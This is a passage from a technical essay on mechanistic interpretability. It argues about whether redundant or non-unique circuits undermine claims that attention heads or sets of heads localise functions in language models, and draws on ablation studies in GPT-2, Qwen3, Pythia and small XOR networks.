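Premise 2 is true less often than the sceptic's argument requires. A head can look replaceable because a suppressing head suppresses less after the ablation, or because accuracy stays the same even though the margin has halved. The effects of the reader heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B are mostly additive, so each head is necessary for its own small part of the score.

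Premise 1 also doesn't specify what the head has to be necessary *for*. Mueller notes that researchers often keep a component only if changing it changes the model's final output, which can miss relevant components. For example, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature (a learned direction in the model's activations) that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller searched again with that feature's activation as the target, the search found upstream features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Similarly, a head may be necessary for an intermediate result even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

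Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In *"Necessary and Sufficient" in Biology Is Not Necessarily Necessary* (2018), Yoshihara and Yoshihara object to using this phrase to summarise experiments in which silencing some neurons stops a behaviour and activating them triggers it. In logic, the phrase means that one thing occurs exactly when the other does, which those two experiments can't establish. The same objection applies to calling a head necessary and sufficient because it passes one ablation test and one denoising test.

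### Naming a set instead of a head

One can also keep premise 1 and apply it to sets of heads. The model fails when A and B are both missing and works when only those two are running, so the function is located in {A, B} by the sceptic's own standard. Each head is a minimal sufficient set by itself, and {A, B} is the union of the two. Redundancy therefore makes the location larger, but does not show that the function has no location.

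The problem with this reply is that the whole model is also necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a claim about a set of heads needs a limit on the set's size. The three name movers and their eight backups make up 8% of GPT-2 small's heads, so naming them narrows the search a lot, and much more than naming the very large induction community in Pythia-2.8B does.

Any particular limit is arbitrary, so the set should also beat random sets of the same size from the same layers. Most importantly, the claim should predict the results of joint ablations that nobody has yet run. A claim that names the whole model makes no such predictions. Suppose a researcher instead says that any one of six heads is enough for the right answer. Of the 63 ways to remove at least one of these heads, six are the single removals that probably prompted the claim. For the other 57, the claim predicts that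 the answer will fail only when all six heads are removed. If the heads instead contributed equal shares to a narrow margin, the answer would fail after far fewer removals.

Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that random sets are not always a demanding enough comparison, though the study covered MLP neurons rather than heads. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same selected neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

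The model depends on these neurons without getting any information from them about which capital is right, so this result only looks like a successful localisation of knowledge about capitals. The neurons have nearly the same values whatever the question, and when Yavuz replaced those values with ones from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Resampling from other examples of the same task is an easy check, and it would be just as useful for heads.

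### Many explanations of one small network

Several different sets of heads may also pass the same tests, in which case it seems arbitrary to name one of them as the function's location. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate.

Their main example was a network with no attention heads and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

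The researchers first ran each possible subnetwork with everything else removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on every input. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each subnetwork as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per subnetwork.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that carried each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

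The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. The search accepted every subnetwork that worked, even if it contained a smaller one that also worked, so 85 is not a count of minimal sufficient sets. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and many procedures can produce the same outputs for four inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four. Language models have to use the same components for many tasks, which may rule out some alternatives. But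 even in the small networks, choosing explanations by simplicity did not narrow them down to one.

### Two circuits for the Mary-and-John task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that a function in a language model has no unique location. (This is not the team that sorted connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They looked for circuits that could run with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

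On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one of them. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of circuits had accuracies between 91% and 100% and overlaps between 5% and 11%.

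Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active at once in normal operation, each able to support the task independently. The results of their removal experiments don't fit this well. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Removing only the second had the same effect. Each time, the other circuit was still there, apart from the 96 connections the two share. If the circuits were independent alternatives, the model should have kept working, as it does in Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two parallel circuits.

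The most likely explanation is that some of the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits. The remaining connections may also interfere with the answer, or zeroing over a thousand connections may have broken something else. In any of these cases, the experiment shows that two circuits can each produce the answer when run alone, but it doesn't show that the model has a backup.

The overlap is also larger than it seems. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, so 96 is twice the number expected by chance. In a larger experiment with 20 circuits averaging 929 connections, 11 connections appeared in all 20. We would expect none if the circuits were unrelated. Those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy. I think this is better evidence for a common core than against one.

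From these 11 connections, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three that reached 86.7% accuracy on its own. Removing any one of the three from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or above, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Each connection is therefore dispensable on its own, but each pair is a blocking set, and researchers can report this by naming sets of connections instead of single ones.

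The result is odd, though, because the three connections form one chain. Cutting any of them already interrupts it, so it is hard to see why a second cut should do so much more damage. A score of 31% also means that the model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one, so the ablation has done more than delete information. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a replacement other than zero.

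When the researchers prohibited all three connections, they could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task. They could find one if they used only prompts that name the recipient first ("When Mary and John...") or only prompts that name the recipient second ("When John and Mary..."). They take this as evidence that the core isn't essential once we split the task by word order. But a circuit that handles only one word order can copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated. It may be performing a different function that gives the same answers on a narrower range of inputs.

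### How much the criterion matters

Other search methods also gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the random seed or the order in which a program considered the heads. How much the circuits varied depended greatly on what the circuit had to do. The table compares runs on the Mary-and-John task. Rows for the same method are the safest to compare.

| Search method | What varied between the rows | In every run | In at least one run | Average accuracy |
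|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgePruning | Match the answer only | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| EdgePruning | Match the full next-token distribution | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| ACDC | Replace connections with zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| ACDC | Replace connections with corrupted values | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |

With EdgePruning, the share of connections common to every run rose from 5% to 29% when the circuit had to match the model's full distribution of predictions. With ACDC, it rose from 4% to 29% when corrupted values replaced zeros. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the full distribution forces the search to keep connections unrelated to the task. This is a reasonable objection, but at least part of the non-uniqueness comes from setting such weak requirements for the circuit.

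The researchers' theoretical argument supports the same conclusion. If connections add their contributions to the answer, many different subsets of connections will have nearly the same total. The right name also only needs a higher score than the wrong one, so small differences between the totals don't matter. Their proof ignores normalisation and assumes that contributions are approximately linear.

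Redundancy can produce a very large number of minimal sufficient sets. If 20 heads each add 1 to the logit difference and the behaviour requires a total of 10, any ten heads form such a set. There are 184,756 of these sets, and some pairs of them share no heads. The model is better described as 20 heads that each contribute 1 than by a list of these sets, which are not separate mechanisms.

Yavuz found a similar dependence on the margin in a second experiment on MLP neurons. The questions needed two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of twelve neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 28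 of 32 cases, while copying activations from random neurons never did.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data, so this pattern is tentative and needs to be tested again.

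Adding up the effects of individual neurons is enough to explain why separate groups can each reverse the margin. Suppose copying any one of four neurons lowers the margin by 2. If the margin starts at 3, any two neurons can reverse it, so the four can be split into two pairs that each do so. If the margin starts at 5, reversing it takes three neurons, and any two groups of three must overlap. In Yavuz's data, a scaled sum of the neurons' single effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

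These subsets also show why a claim of sufficiency should specify the behaviour. Where two separate subsets each worked, copying either one made the model prefer the intermediate answer. But each subset is also a blocking set for the right answer, because the right answer loses its lead when that subset is overwritten. Two separate blocking sets suggest that the model needs something from both, which is the opposite of redundancy.

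*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) trained an adjustable gate on each attention head's output in models from the Llama 3 family. It used the gates to classify heads as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to a task, and found several sparse sets of heads that were each sufficient for the task. Non-uniqueness therefore occurs in attention heads as well as in connections and neurons.

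### Different circuits that do the same thing

A model may compute an answer in only one way even if we find two different circuits for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompts used words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of them. ACDC extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, 75 in total.

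Most of the apparent specialisation of the circuits in Pythia-1.4B came from rerunning the search. Circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, but circuits from the same band shared only 39%.

The study then took connections that appeared in only one condition, added them to the core that all five conditions shared, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain in the connections' own condition. Adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest. These circuits therefore seem to be overlapping samples of one mechanism.

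This conclusion would be weak if the method always found one mechanism. To check this, the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required copying a word from the prompt, and another required recalling a memorised answer. Separate ablations confirmed that the first rule relied on attention heads and the second on MLPs in six of the trained models. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a difference between mechanisms, at least when it is this large.

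The study's other causal evidence is less useful. Copying the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another usually transferred the answer too. But this worked best in late layers, often the last or nearly the last, and success there can't show that the earlier steps were the same. Denoising in late layers has the same limitation.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three explanations for finding several circuits: the search is unstable, several small circuits are equally valid descriptions, or the model really has independent pathways. It concludes that its evidence supports the first two, and that only ablating several circuits together could establish the third. Its results already count against complete, independent backup circuits, because removing a single circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. The model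 may still have substitutes for individual steps.

Researchers can answer the objection about non-uniqueness fairly well by extracting several circuits, testing whether each works on the others' prompts, and ablating them separately and together. If the circuits share a core and differ only in interchangeable additions, the localisation claim should name the core and the additions. If separate circuits each still work when the others are ablated, the claim should name all of them.

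### Members that work in different ways

A set might also be just a list of unrelated heads that happen to produce the same answer. The backup name movers make this a real possibility, because they differ in where they attend and what they copy.

The three-connection chain in GPT-2 is probably a more extreme example. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally lowers the score of a name that other heads favour, so it seems strange that a chain ending in this head could produce the right name.

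A likely explanation is that the ablation changed what the head does. The chain has no connections to the parts of head 10.7 that determine where it attends, so the head presumably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses every name it attends to will suppress "John" more, which leaves "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

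If this is right, adding mentions of "Mary" before the sentence should make the chain fail. With three mentions of "Mary" and two of "John", it would output "John", although the right answer would still be "Mary". The name movers should be much less sensitive to the count. This test would be easy to run, and it shows how to find out whether two sets of heads that give the same answers use different methods.

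In *Measures of Degeneracy and Redundancy in Biological Networks* (1999), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman call elements that perform the same function "redundant" if they are identical and "degenerate" if they differ in structure. Degenerate elements can produce different outputs in other contexts, so they are not spare copies. Price and Friston, in *Degeneracy and Cognitive Anatomy* (2002), applied degeneracy to brain damage. If different brain systems can each support a task, damage to one may cause no deficit, so studies of patients with damage to a single system can fail to identify any of them.

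When the heads in a set work differently, a localisation claim about the whole set has to be less specific, but it can still be informative. The claim "these heads sustain the right answer on these prompts" can be true whatever methods the heads use, whereas "these heads copy the name that occurs once" describes a mechanism and is true only of the heads that use it. A claim about a mixed set should separate the heads by method and specify the inputs on which their outputs would differ.

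### Which claim to make

One option is to keep single heads as the unit and give each a graded share of the function. This works well when contributions add up, as they mostly do for Gao and Gao's readers. A head whose contribution to the logit difference changes greatly when other heads are absent would be evidence against this option. Nam and colleagues found that a head's role often depends on which others are active, so a share measured in the intact model may not be a stable property of the head.

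Naming sets of heads deals with that dependence directly, because it specifies which combinations sustain the behaviour. A joint ablation would count against a named set if the result differed from the prediction, as in Wang and colleagues' greedy search. The approach would also lose its value if there were thousands of minimal sufficient sets, or if the sets changed with every new sample of prompts.

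A third possibility is to specify the algorithm and let the components that implement it vary. The copying results support this, since circuits with quite different connections were largely interchangeable. It would be evidence against a single algorithm if two circuits gave the same answers on the original prompts but failed in different ways on new ones, or if two incompatible algorithms fit the network equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR. If there is no limit on which components can implement the algorithm, the claim describes what the model computes but not where.

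Finally, one might stop treating the head as the unit of localisation, on the view that functions are spread across parts of many heads. Removing some heads damages several unrelated tasks, which supports this view. The best evidence against it would be a function that depends on a few whole heads and hardly at all on randomly chosen ones. Saha Roy's transplant of eight heads out of 1,600 comes close to showing this, at least for the last step of the decision.

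Smaller units have the same problem, since several different sets of connections or neurons can pass the same test. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections reappeared in all three searches on the same frequency band. But the core shared by all five conditions included all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the word to be copied. For this function, heads were easier to locate reliably than the connections between them. A strong case for replacing heads as the unit of analysis would need units that predict the results of new joint ablations better than heads do, without covering a much larger part of the model.
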